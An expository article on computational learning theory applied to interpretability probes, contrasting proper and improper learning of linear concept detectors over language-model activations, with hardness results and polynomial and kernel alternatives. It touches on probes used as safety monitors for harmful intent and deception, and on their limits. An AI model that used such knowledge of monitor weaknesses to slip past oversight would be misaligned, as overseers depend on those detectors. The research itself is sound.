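# Proper and improper learning of concept detectors, and what tractability costs in interpretability

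## What are proper and improper learning of a concept detector?

Proper and improper learning are terms from computational learning theory, which studies what algorithms can learn from examples and how fast. A proper learner must return a rule of a prescribed form. An improper learner may return any rule that predicts about as well as the best rule of that form. The distinction matters for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because researchers often prescribe a very simple form, consisting of one direction in the space of a model's internal states and a threshold along it. People can inspect a direction, but an algorithm may not be able to find the best one in reasonable time.

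### Activation vectors and linear probes

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its input. The vector's length, d, depends on the model. It is 3,584 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, two of the models that Tsatsos (2026) examined in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Researchers often represent a whole prompt as one vector by averaging over its tokens. Tsatsos averages over the last eight.

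A concept detector is any classifier that takes an activation vector and outputs whether a concept, such as harmful intent, is present. To train one, researchers run the language model on labeled prompts, record the activation vectors, and fit a classifier to predict the labels from the vectors. This does not change the language model. Because the model already computes the activations when it runs, a simple detector adds little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes simple detectors that catch harmful output while the model is still producing it.

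The most common concept detector is the linear probe. It has a weight vector w, with one weight for each of the d activations, and a threshold t. Its output is

sign(w·x − t),

where w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and the sign is +1 (concept present) when the quantity is zero or more and −1 otherwise.

With d = 3, w = (2, −1, 0.5) and t = 1, the activation vector x = (1.2, 0.4, 0.6) has a weighted sum of 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.3, which is above the threshold, so the probe detects the concept. For (0.3, 0.8, 1.0), the sum is 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the probe does not detect it. Adding (1, 2, 0) to the first vector changes two of its three coordinates a good deal but leaves the score at 2.3, because (1, 2, 0) is perpendicular to w. As Tsatsos points out, only the component of x along w affects the score.

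The points with w·x = t form a hyperplane perpendicular to w, and the probe's output depends only on which side of it x lies. The points on one side make up a halfspace, and theorists also call the classifier a halfspace. The vector w is the probe's direction. When people say that a model "has a direction for" harmfulness or truth, they mean a vector like w.

### Error, OPT and agnostic learning

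Suppose we draw pairs (x, y) from a fixed probability distribution, where x is an activation vector and the label y is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. A detector's error rate is the probability that it gives x the wrong label when we draw a new pair.

Learning a halfspace is tractable in the easiest case, called the realizable case, where some halfspace labels everything correctly. Each training example gives a linear inequality in the unknown w and t, and linear programming finds values that satisfy all of them in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*).

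Labels for concepts like "harmful intent" are seldom so obliging. Annotators disagree, and two prompts with nearly the same activations may carry opposite labels. Agnostic learning drops the assumption that any halfspace is perfect, and with it any assumption about where the labels come from. Let OPT be the lowest error rate that any halfspace achieves on the distribution. (Strictly it is an infimum: halfspaces come as close to it as one likes.) An agnostic learner must, with high probability, return a classifier whose error is at most

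OPT + ε,

for whatever small ε its user chooses.

The guarantee is relative to the error of the best halfspace. If the best halfspace errs on 4% of cases and ε is 0.01, the learner's error must be at most 5%. If the best halfspace errs on 30%, an error of 31% is enough, though that is too high for a safety monitor. The guarantee is still harder to meet than the routine use of linear probes might suggest. Logistic regression, the usual method, returns a halfspace, but it minimizes a smooth penalty on the scores rather than the number of mistakes, so on some data its halfspace can be far worse than the best one.

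### The class to beat and the class to output

The target OPT + ε uses halfspaces only as the standard of comparison, so the learner doesn't have to return one. The class of classifiers that the learner has to match, which Servedio notes theorists sometimes call the "touchstone" class, can therefore differ from the class from which it may pick its output.

A proper learner for halfspaces must output a halfspace. An improper learner may output any classifier that runs in polynomial time, but its error must still be at most that of the best halfspace plus ε. Without the limit on running time, an improper learner could output its training data with an instruction to search for the best halfspace whenever a new input arrives, which would only postpone the computation.

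"Improper" is not a criticism. Every proper learner also satisfies the definition of an improper one, so dropping the restriction can only make the task easier, and an improper learner may even achieve error below OPT. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, call the two kinds of learning essentially equivalent in the number of training examples they require. They differ in computation, since some classes have an efficient improper learner even though proper learning is intractable.

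### A case where the difference matters

The classical case, from Pitt and Valiant (1988), concerns logical formulas. Their paper, *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, also gave the general definition of learning one class "by" another. Inputs are now strings of n bits. A 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula is an OR of three terms, each an AND of some bits or their negations. An example is (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND NOT x₄) OR x₅. Some such formula labels every example correctly, so the setting is realizable. The learner must find a formula that does nearly as well.

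A learner that must answer with a 3-term DNF formula faces an intractable problem. Servedio sketches the argument, which starts from graph colouring. The problem is to decide whether points joined by edges can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. It is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Servedio then turns the graph into training data. Each point i becomes a positive example with a 0 in position i and 1s everywhere else. Each edge between i and j becomes a negative example with 0s in positions i and j and 1s everywhere else.

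Suppose the graph has a valid colouring. For each colour, write down the AND of all the bits whose points do not have that colour. The positive example for a red point satisfies the red term, since its only 0 is at a bit that the red term leaves out. The negative example for an edge could satisfy the red term only if both ends were red, which the colouring forbids. Take four points with edges 1–2, 2–3, 1–3 and 3–4, and colour points 1 and 4 red, point 2 green and point 3 blue. The formula is

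(x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄),

and it gets all eight examples right. The construction also runs backwards: from any three terms that fit the examples one can read off a colouring. So run a proper learner on these examples with ε below one over their number. It then cannot afford a single mistake, and if a colouring exists it must in effect find one. Hence no efficient proper learner exists unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly, which few computer scientists believe. Pitt and Valiant proved the same for every fixed number of terms from two upwards.

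The learner can succeed in polynomial time if it may answer in a different form. By the distributive law, an OR of three ANDs equals an AND of short ORs, each made by taking one literal (a bit or its negation) from each of the three ANDs, with one OR for every possible choice. This is a 3-CNF formula, an AND of clauses with at most three literals each. There are at most about (2n)³ possible clauses, or 8 million when n is 100. The learner starts with all of them and removes every clause that is false on some positive example, so the remaining formula accepts all the positive examples. It also rejects all the negative ones, because it keeps every clause of the true formula and each negative example makes at least one of those clauses false. With enough examples, the formula is accurate on new inputs too. Pitt and Valiant, who credit the observation to R. Boppana, remark that a change of representation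 can often make a hard learning task easy.

What became of the colouring? The 3-CNF formula does not contain it in any usable form. For the graph above, the formula

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₂ OR x₃) AND (x₁ OR x₃) AND (x₃ OR x₄)

already labels every example correctly, and it is nothing more than a list of the edges. The same recipe works for any graph at all. Four points that are all joined to one another have no valid 3-colouring, yet an AND of six two-literal clauses fits all ten of their examples. So the improper learner's success on such data is no evidence that a 3-term formula exists, let alone a clue to what it is.

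The DNF case is realizable, but a similar gap can appear when the labels are arbitrary. The blog post *Computational Complexity of Binary Classification* gives an example obtained from the language model GPT 5.5 Pro. The inputs are three-literal clauses. Each classifier in the class corresponds to a true/false assignment to n variables and labels a clause by whether the assignment satisfies it. Learning this class properly would mean solving 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem. An improper learner can instead store the majority label for each clause in a table with on the order of n³ entries. With enough data, the table predicts as well as the best assignment, without the learner having to find an assignment.

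Improper learning is not always known to make a problem tractable. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026) discusses regions bounded by two hyperplanes, for which proper learning is NP-hard and no polynomial-time improper algorithm is known for arbitrary data.

### Two reasons to give up the halfspace

For concept detectors, the class to beat is the halfspaces, and the improper learner's output usually takes one of these forms:

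- A polynomial threshold function (PTF) outputs the sign of a polynomial in the activations; Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained polynomial detectors for harmful prompts, with the linear probe as the degree-1 case.
- A kernel machine scores an input by its weighted similarity to the training examples, as does the non-linear probe in *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026).
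- An MLP probe is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, such as the one of hidden width 256 that Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used to detect falsehoods.

People mostly use these forms because they think no halfspace detects the concept well. Suppose a concept is present exactly when two activations have opposite signs, and the four points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally likely. No line classifies more than three of the four points correctly, so OPT is 25%, and better optimization cannot lower it. The polynomial −x₁x₂ is positive at exactly the two points where the concept is present, so it makes no mistakes. Oldfield and colleagues argue along these lines, citing growing evidence that not all features have a simple linear structure, and Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work suggesting that models represent deception along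 many directions at once.

How often this happens depends on the shape of the data. Hai and Li (2026) show in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that when the two classes form Gaussian clouds with the same covariance, no classifier separates them better than the best linear probe. If the activations lie on a curved surface instead, kernel and MLP probes can outperform even the best linear probe.

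Another reason, and the subject here, is that a good halfspace may exist but be hard to find. OPT is then low, but no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a halfspace that comes close to it. Similarly, in the DNF problem, three good terms may exist that no efficient search can find. An improper learner can sometimes reach the same accuracy by outputting something other than a halfspace. Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006) gave the first efficient algorithm of this sort in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, under assumptions about the input distribution.

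The two situations are easy to confuse because they can produce the same error rates. Suppose an auditor trains a linear probe and an MLP probe on the same plentiful data, and on fresh prompts they err 30% and 3% of the time. OPT may be 30%, in which case the concept does not lie along any direction, or it may be 2%, in which case the training procedure missed the direction that achieves it. The same ambiguity applies to the gains of up to 10% in accuracy over linear probes that Oldfield and colleagues report for some models and categories of harmful prompt, because they compare a polynomial with the linear probe that training produced, which may not be the best one. Finding a good halfspace proves that one exists, but a failed search does not prove that none exists, because that requires ruling out every direction in a space of several thousand dimensions.

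A flexible detector gives up nothing if no suitable halfspace exists, but if one exists and is merely hard to find, the detector can identify the concept without revealing a direction that would have worked. Diakonikolas and colleagues call a proper hypothesis easy to interpret and note that it is the most succinct one available. A single direction also makes some measurements possible. Tsatsos, for example, reported that further training rotated the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts by 17° to 35°. If achieving accuracy means giving up that direction, which of the claims people make for linear probes no longer hold?

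## Why is the best linear detector hard to find?

Linear programming quickly finds a halfspace that satisfies the inequalities from all the training examples, if one exists. Suppose ten labels out of a thousand are wrong, so that the inequalities contradict one another and the program has no solution. We could delete the ten mislabeled examples and run it again if we knew which they were, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten examples out of a thousand.

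The best linear detector is hard to find even with plenty of data. Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips (2026), in *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, recall the classical result that with on the order of d/ε² examples, every halfspace's error on the sample is within ε of its true error. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, that is about 41 million examples, times a constant, which is large, but the requirement grows only polynomially in d and 1/ε. The remaining difficulty is searching for a halfspace that makes close to the fewest possible mistakes on those examples.

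### Nearly perfect, or no better than chance

Johnson and Preparata proved in 1978 that finding the best halfspace is NP-hard. An agnostic learner may settle for slightly less than the best, however, and for a long time the hardness results covered only learners that came very close to it. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket, 2017) reports that the strongest of the early results ruled out coming within a factor of 85/84 of the best accuracy. It was still possible that some method could always find a halfspace with 97% accuracy when one with 99% accuracy existed.

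Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006), in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, closed off that possibility. For every ε > 0, they showed, it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of data set:

- those on which some halfspace is right on at least a 1 − ε fraction of the points;
- those on which no halfspace is right on more than a 1/2 + ε fraction.

Guruswami and Raghavendra independently proved the same theorem, and their version holds even when every coordinate is 0 or 1. The theorem could hardly be stronger, because any hyperplane gets at least half the points right if we choose the better of the two ways to label its sides.

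When ε = 0.01, a proper learner that met the agnostic guarantee would return a halfspace with about 98% accuracy on data of the first kind. No halfspace exceeds 51% accuracy on data of the second kind, so counting the mistakes of the learner's output would tell the two kinds apart. Therefore, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly, no efficient proper learner can meet this guarantee, or even the much weaker one of 52% accuracy whenever 99% is possible.

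### How a puzzle becomes a training set

The proofs encode a computational problem as training data, as the graph-colouring argument did for DNF formulas. The construction is harder here because a poor solution to the problem must give a halfspace almost no gain in accuracy.

Hardness proofs often start from Label Cover, a puzzle on a graph in which each vertex must receive one of k labels and each edge allows only certain pairs of labels on the vertices it joins. It is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some labeling satisfies every edge from puzzles in which every labeling violates most edges. The reduction gives each vertex k coordinates, one for each possible label. A halfspace represents the choice of a vertex's seventh label by putting all of that vertex's weight on its seventh coordinate. Theorists call such a halfspace a dictator because a single coordinate decides the outcome.

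The training data must therefore suit dictators and defeat halfspaces that are far from being one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple "dictatorship test", which generates labeled points for one vertex as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose the label b, which is +1 or −1.
2. Mark each of the k coordinates as noisy with probability ε, independently of the others.
3. Set every coordinate that is not noisy to bη, where η is a tiny positive number.
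4. Draw every noisy coordinate from a standard normal distribution.

Let k = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and η = 10⁻⁸. A dictator depends on one coordinate. That coordinate is clean 99% of the time, and its sign then equals the label b. When it is noisy, its sign is a coin toss, so the dictator's accuracy is 99.5%. A halfspace that weights all the coordinates equally has an accuracy of only about 50.0004%, because the 9,900 or so clean coordinates add up to about 0.0001 in size, while the hundred or so noisy ones add up to a random number whose typical size is 10.

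Between these extremes, a halfspace that spreads its weight over two or three coordinates loses little accuracy. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues sketch a proof that, when η is small enough, any halfspace with accuracy noticeably above one half has a coordinate that carries at least a fraction ε³/8 of its total squared weight. At most 8/ε³ coordinates can be that heavy. This bound is crude, but it does not grow with k, so for large k the heavy coordinates of a successful halfspace give a comparatively short list of candidate labels for the vertex.

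A full reduction does this for all the vertices at once. It also restricts the data to a subspace in which the weights of neighbouring vertices must agree. If the puzzle has a solution, choosing one dictator for each vertex gives a halfspace that classifies nearly all the points correctly. If the puzzle is unsolvable, no halfspace does noticeably better than chance, because such a halfspace would yield short lists of labels, and picking from the lists at random would satisfy more edges than any labelling can.

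Feldman and colleagues use a different approach that makes it easier to see where the one half comes from. They start from vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few vertices of a graph as possible so that every edge has at least one chosen end. Each vertex i has an unknown xᵢ and the equation xᵢ = 0. Each edge between i and j has three equations, xᵢ + xⱼ = 1, xᵢ = 1 and xⱼ = 1, which cannot all hold at once. If xᵢ is 1 for every vertex in a cover and 0 for the rest, exactly two of the three equations hold for each edge, but the equation xᵢ = 0 fails for each vertex in the cover. A smaller cover therefore satisfies more equations.

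The difference is modest at first, so Feldman and colleagues widen it by combining the equations until either some assignment satisfies nearly all of them or every assignment misses nearly all of them by more than a fixed tolerance. They then replace each equation with two inequalities, one ruling out values that are much too small and the other ruling out values that are much too large. An assignment that solves the equation satisfies both inequalities, while an assignment that misses by more than the tolerance satisfies only one of them. Each labeled example is an inequality in the unknown weights, so these inequalities form a training set on which the best halfspace is either nearly perfect or right about half the time.

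### Worst-case hardness

Every efficient proper algorithm therefore fails on some data sets. This does not make any particular data set hard, and an algorithm may still do well on nearly all the data it is given. The hard examples encode puzzles, and their mix of ordinary random numbers and entries of 10⁻⁸ is not what one would expect from a language model. The theorem does not determine whether activation vectors are closer to these examples or to the easy case, so that has to be tested empirically.

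An auditor's search may end with a halfspace that is only 51% accurate. Assuming P ≠ NP, no efficient test can determine for every data set whether another halfspace reaches 99%.

The theorem also applies only to learners that must return a halfspace. For learners that may return anything, the evidence of hardness depends on cryptographic and average-case assumptions, as *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) explains.

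### The cost of each dimension

NP-hardness does not precisely determine the running time. As Munteanu and colleagues point out, it is compatible with an algorithm whose running time grows like (1/ε)^(d/1,000,000), which would be usable for d in the thousands.

An exhaustive search is always possible. One can shift and tilt any hyperplane until it touches d of the n data points without crossing any other point, so there are only about nᵈ essentially different hyperplanes to consider. The best exact algorithms take time of order nᵈ. If the learner's error rate may exceed the lowest possible by ε, the best known algorithm takes time of about 1/εᵈ after one pass over the data. Munteanu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can lower either exponent if the affine degeneracy conjecture is true.

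The conjecture concerns the problem of deciding whether, among n points with whole-number coordinates in d dimensions, some d + 1 lie on a common hyperplane. In the plane, any two points lie on a line, so the problem is to decide whether some three do. According to the conjecture, no algorithm can solve this problem in time nᵈ⁻ᶜ for any c > 0.

The reduction replaces each point with a red copy, shifted by a tiny amount γ along the first axis, and a blue copy, shifted by γ the other way. A halfspace's surplus is the number of red points it contains minus the number of blue ones. If its boundary passes well clear of an original point, both copies land on the same side and add nothing to the surplus. If the boundary passes through the original point, it separates the copies, and the halfspace containing the red copy gains one. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on a line,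 and a fourth point, (0, 3), lies to its left. The red copies of the first three points are to the right of the line and their blue copies are to the left, while both copies of (0, 3) are to the left. The halfspace to the right therefore has a surplus of three. If no three points were on a line, no halfspace could have a surplus above two.

That last claim is the difficult part of the proof, because a hyperplane might pass through three of the tiny gaps even if the original points are not exactly in line. The whole-number coordinates rule this out. Because of them, a certain measure of how far the last point lies from the hyperplane through the others must be a multiple of a fixed fraction. A small enough γ keeps the measure below that fraction, so it must be zero. Munteanu and colleagues take γ = 1/(6dᵈ⁺²N²ᵈ), where N is the largest coordinate. For the four points above, γ is 1/7,776.

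The bound concerns an unusual kind of data. With a thousand original points in the plane, the learner must distinguish a case where the best halfspace gets 1,003 of the 2,000 coloured points right from one where it gets only 1,002. OPT is almost 50%, and the learner fails if it gets even one fewer point right than the best halfspace. For a concept that some linear probe detects with 1% error, the theorem of Feldman and colleagues is the relevant one. Putting d = 4,096 into 1/εᵈ also wouldn't give a valid running time, because the informal bounds treat d as a constant. Munteanu and colleagues note that these bounds do not exclude algorithms that take time 2^(1/ε) multiplied by a polynomial in d.

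Munteanu and colleagues give two further results that do not depend on the conjecture. One relies instead on the k-Sum conjecture, which concerns deciding whether k of n given integers add up to zero, and yields exponents of about d/2 instead of d. In *Improved Quantum Algorithms for Subset Sum and k-SUM*, Chukhin, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found faster quantum algorithms for that problem. They still list the old running time for ordinary computers, which would be essentially optimal if the k-Sum conjecture is true.

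The other result doesn't depend on a conjecture, but it applies only to algorithms that learn about the data solely through sidedness queries, which return whether a given point is above, below or on a given hyperplane. Such an algorithm needs on the order of nᵈ queries to solve the problem exactly and 1/εᵈ to solve it approximately. Munteanu and colleagues argue that essentially all known algorithms for this problem work that way. Logistic regression doesn't, because it uses the size of w·x as well as its sign, but it also isn't designed to minimize mistakes.

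### A promised margin

In the hard examples, points can lie extremely close to the best hyperplane. Suppose instead that the data are scaled to unit length, and that the halfspace the learner is compared with gets credit for a correct classification only if the point lies at least γ from its hyperplane. The learner's own halfspace needs no such margin. In *Efficient Learning of Linear Perceptrons*, Ben-David and Simon worked out how much this lower standard helps.

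Their algorithm goes through all small subsets of the training data, computes the widest-margin separating hyperplane for each subset that has one, and keeps the hyperplane that makes the fewest mistakes on the whole sample. To match every halfspace at margin γ, it has to consider subsets of up to about 1 + 4/γ⁴ points. For any fixed γ, the number of such subsets is polynomial in the sample size, so the algorithm counts as efficient. But the subsets have up to 65 points at γ = 0.5 and up to 40,001 at γ = 0.1.

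Ben-David and Simon proved that no algorithm can also run in time polynomial in 1/γ unless P = NP. Their hard data sets have a margin of 1/√(36d), which is 1/384 for d = 4,096. (For comparison, two random unit vectors in that many dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/64.) Since 1/γ is 6√d for these data sets, an algorithm that ran in time polynomial in 1/γ would solve an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in d. In terms of agnostic learning, proper learning in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/γ is NP-hard (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*).

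The same paper gives a better proper algorithm. Its error is at most 1.01 times the best margin error, plus ε, and its running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε but exponential in roughly 1/γ². Diakonikolas and colleagues also derived a nearly matching lower bound, which implied that proper learners need more time than improper ones, whose exponent is only about 1/γ. That bound is no longer supported, because it assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, and AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the hypothesis in October 2026. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) includes interviews with the two computer scientists who proposed it. The NP-hardness results are unaffected because the new 3-SAT algorithm is still slower than polynomial, as Root.cz's Czech report *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního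 času* notes.

Proper and improper learning still differ when the learner must come within ε of the best margin error, without the factor of 1.01. Improper learners can then run in time equal to a factor that depends only on the margin, multiplied by a polynomial in d and 1/ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that proper learners cannot achieve this unless finding groups of k mutually connected vertices in a graph is much easier than specialists believe.

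### Milder kinds of noise

All these hardness results allow the wrong labels to fall anywhere. Theorists call such noise adversarial, meaning that the guarantee has to hold for the worst arrangement of errors. If the errors are less organized, the problem can become tractable even for arbitrary inputs.

The mildest model is random classification noise. A halfspace assigns a label y to each input x, and each label then flips independently with the same probability η, which is below 1/2. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recount that Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala found an efficient algorithm for this case, and that Cohen improved it to a proper one. One reason this model is easier is that, on average, the flips only multiply the mean of y·x, or of anything else proportional to the label, by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.2, each coordinate of that mean shrinks to 60% of its clean value, so the vector keeps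 its direction. An adversary can change the direction by concentrating the flips in one region.

Labeling errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across prompts, since annotators tend to mislabel the same borderline ones. Massart noise allows for this. As defined in Diakonikolas and Kane (2020), *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, the probability η(x) that a label is flipped can vary from point to point, up to a bound η. A polynomial-time algorithm achieves error η + ε, but *Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* notes that this can be far above OPT + ε. Suppose 5% of prompts are borderline and their labels flip with probability 0.4, while all other labels are correct. The halfspace that defines the correct labels then has an error of 2%, but the algorithm is only guaranteed an error of at most 40% plus ε.

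Both models also assume that a halfspace generated the labels before noise corrupted them. If a concept's true boundary is curved, even the best halfspace mislabels whole regions, and neither model applies. The alternative is to allow arbitrary labels and make assumptions about the inputs, which is the setting where Kalai and colleagues first used polynomials.

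## How do polynomials and kernels avoid the difficulty?

The number of mistakes a halfspace makes is difficult to minimize because it changes only when the hyperplane crosses a data point. Small adjustments to the hyperplane therefore reveal little about which way to move it. Kalai and colleagues instead use a polynomial to compute a real-valued score and minimize the distance between the score and the label, which is easy to do. If the inputs follow a suitable distribution, the resulting detector makes almost as few mistakes as the best halfspace, although it is not a halfspace itself.

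### Polynomial regression

The algorithm takes labeled activation vectors and a degree k:

1. Expand each vector into its monomials of degree at most k, which are the constant 1 and all products of up to k activations, with repeats allowed. For two activations and k = 2, these are 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂².
2. Find the polynomial p, a weighted sum of the monomials, that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y| over the training examples.
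3. Choose the threshold t between −1 and 1 that gives the fewest mistakes on the training examples, and output the detector sign(p(x) − t).

The unknowns in step 2 are the weights, and p(x) is linear in them whatever its degree, so linear programming solves the problem. Each example gets an extra unknown eᵢ, which must be at least p(xᵢ) − yᵢ and at least yᵢ − p(xᵢ), and the program minimizes the sum of the eᵢ. Wrong labels make some of the eᵢ larger, but the program still has a solution. The problem is also convex, meaning that the error of the average of two candidate polynomials never exceeds the average of their errors. A search therefore can't get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

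Step 3 is quick because the number of mistakes changes only when t passes one of the scores p(xᵢ). Trying one value of t between each pair of neighboring scores is therefore enough.

### Why the fit competes with the best halfspace

Let c be the best halfspace, with error OPT, and suppose that some polynomial p* of degree k approximates c closely enough that the mean of |c(x) − p*(x)| is at most ε. The proof only requires that p* exists, so the learner doesn't need to know c or p*.

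The fitted polynomial p is, on average, at least as close to the labels as p* is. The distance |y − p*(x)| is at most |y − c(x)| + |c(x) − p*(x)|. The first term is 2 where c gives the wrong label and 0 elsewhere, so it averages 2·OPT. The second term averages at most ε. So the average distance between p and the labels is at most 2·OPT + ε.

This distance limits how many mistakes the detector makes. If the threshold t is drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the detector mislabels x only when t falls between p(x) and y. For y = 1 and p(x) = 0.4, t must fall between 0.4 and 1, which has probability 0.3. In general, the probability is at most |p(x) − y|/2. A random threshold therefore mislabels, on average, at most OPT + ε/2 of the training examples, and the best threshold does at least as well. With OPT at 4% and ε = 0.01, the average distance is at most 0.09, so the error on the training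 sample is at most 4.5%. The other half of ε covers the difference between the error on the training sample and on fresh data, which is small enough once the number of examples is a suitable polynomial in the number of monomials and 1/ε.

The absolute value matters because flipping a label changes |p(x) − y| by at most 2, but changes the squared error (p(x) − y)² by 4|p(x)|. An adversary could make that change very large by flipping labels where |p(x)| is large. Kalai and colleagues show that fitting by squared error gives only a multiple of OPT. For one such method, their bound is 8·OPT + ε, which is 32% + ε when OPT is 4%.

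The NP-hardness proof does not apply to a polynomial, because its score doesn't show whether a good halfspace exists. A polynomial might reach 70% accuracy on data where no halfspace exceeds 51%. This removes an obstacle but doesn't yet give a guarantee. The guarantee depends on p*, which may or may not exist depending on how the inputs are distributed.

### Approximating a jump

A halfspace's output jumps from −1 to +1 at its boundary. No polynomial can reproduce this jump, and every nonconstant polynomial grows without bound far from the origin. Under a Gaussian marginal, both failures are tolerable on average because few points lie very close to any given hyperplane and very large values are extremely rare.

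The Gaussian assumption also makes the number of dimensions irrelevant to the approximation. If x is standard normal in d dimensions and w has unit length, then w·x is standard normal in one dimension. So if a polynomial q in one variable approximates the jump, q(w·x) is a polynomial of the same degree in the d activations, with the same average error.

For a jump at zero, the best straight line is about 0.85z, with an average absolute error of 0.52. The best cubic is about 1.24z − 0.19z³, with an average absolute error of 0.40. The target is 1 for positive z, and the cubic is close to it at z = 1 (1.05) and z = 2 (0.96). The cubic is far from the target at z = 0.1 (0.12) and z = 3 (about −1.4), but a standard normal variable exceeds 3 only about once in 740 draws.

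*Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer, 2026) gives a short proof of how fast the error falls as the degree rises. The proof first smooths the halfspace f by replacing f(x) with the average of f(ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·Y), where Y is a fresh standard normal vector and ρ is slightly below 1. This turns the jump at the boundary into a steep slope. The smoothed function differs from f by order √(1 − ρ) on average, mostly near the boundary.

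The next step is to approximate the smoothed function with Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under the Gaussian distribution. Any halfspace is an infinite sum of them, and smoothing multiplies the part of degree j by ρʲ. High-degree parts therefore shrink rapidly, and dropping everything above degree k adds an error of at most ρᵏ⁺¹. To bring the smoothing error down to ε, 1 − ρ must be of order ε². The error from dropping terms is then about exp(−kε²), up to a constant in the exponent, so a degree of order log(1/ε)/ε² is enough.

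In 2010, Diakonikolas, Kane and Nelson found a more delicate smoothing that removes the logarithm and gives degree O(1/ε²). Ganzburg showed that the degree cannot be of smaller order. Kalai and colleagues had obtained O(1/ε⁴) by bounding the squared error, which falls only as 1/√k for degree k, and taking the square root to get a bound of order k^(−1/4) on the absolute error. Pesenti and colleagues point out that bounding the absolute error through the squared error accounts for the whole gap. Using the lower degree requires a version of the learning theorem that assumes only a small absolute error, as *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) states it.

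The learning argument works for any class of detectors that low-degree polynomials can approximate, not only halfspaces. Pesenti and colleagues bound the degree in terms of the size of a detector's boundary, weighted by the Gaussian density. For a concept that is present only when K linear conditions all hold, the degree is of order (log K)/ε², up to a factor logarithmic in 1/ε.

### The cost in time and memory

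With d activations and degree k, the number of monomials is the binomial coefficient C(d + k, k), which grows like dᵏ for fixed k. A degree of O(1/ε²) therefore gives a running time of d^O(1/ε²), and the algorithm needs a similar number of examples. This is polynomial in d for fixed ε, but not polynomial in 1/ε, because halving ε multiplies the exponent by four.

For d = 4,096, the output already becomes very large at degree 3. The last column applies the argument above to halfspaces through the origin, with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data:

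| Degree | Coefficients | Storage at 4 bytes each | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,097 | 16 kilobytes | OPT + 0.26 |
| 2 | 8,394,753 | 34 megabytes | OPT + 0.26 |
| 3 | 11,470,030,849 | 46 gigabytes | OPT + 0.20 |

Degree 2 is no better than degree 1 here because squares and products of pairs don't change when x becomes −x, while the output of a halfspace through the origin changes sign. With 11.5 billion coefficients, the learner's error rate may still be 20 percentage points higher than that of the best halfspace. For an approximation error of 0.1, the explicit bound of Pesenti and colleagues gives a degree of about 2,400. That bound is crude, but no sharper analysis would make the method practical at this size.

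The guarantees are worst-case, and a low-degree polynomial may do much better on particular data. For example, Kalai and colleagues showed that for halfspaces through the origin and inputs uniform on a sphere, a method that is essentially the degree-1 version has an error of order OPT·√log(1/OPT) + ε, which is small whenever OPT is small. They also showed that, for any fixed ε, the full method runs in polynomial time on every log-concave distribution. These include all Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions over convex sets.

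Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* that no statistical query algorithm, even an improper one, can be much faster than polynomial regression. Statistical query algorithms use the data only through estimates of averages, as many standard learning methods do. The proof relies on a labeling that has no correlation with any polynomial of degree below k, yet agrees with a hidden halfspace noticeably more than half the time. Such labels are very hard to distinguish from coin tosses using statistical queries. By linear programming duality, such a labeling exists when no polynomial of degree below k approximates the halfspace well enough. The same approximation degree therefore determines both how fast polynomial regression runs and how fast any statistical query algorithm can run. Tikhonov and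 Vasilyan (2026) proved in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* that learners that must return a halfspace can now match this dependence on d.

### Kernels and the margin

A kernel machine can use a vast number of monomials without writing them down. Take the kernel K(x, x′) = (x·x′)². Multiplied out, it is the sum of xᵢxⱼx′ᵢx′ⱼ over all pairs i, j, which is the inner product of two vectors that list every pairwise product. For d = 4,096 those vectors have 16.8 million entries each, but computing K takes only about 4,096 multiplications. This is the kernel trick. It works for any fitting method that uses the inputs only through inner products, and the fitted detector then has the score

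α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₘK(xₘ, x),

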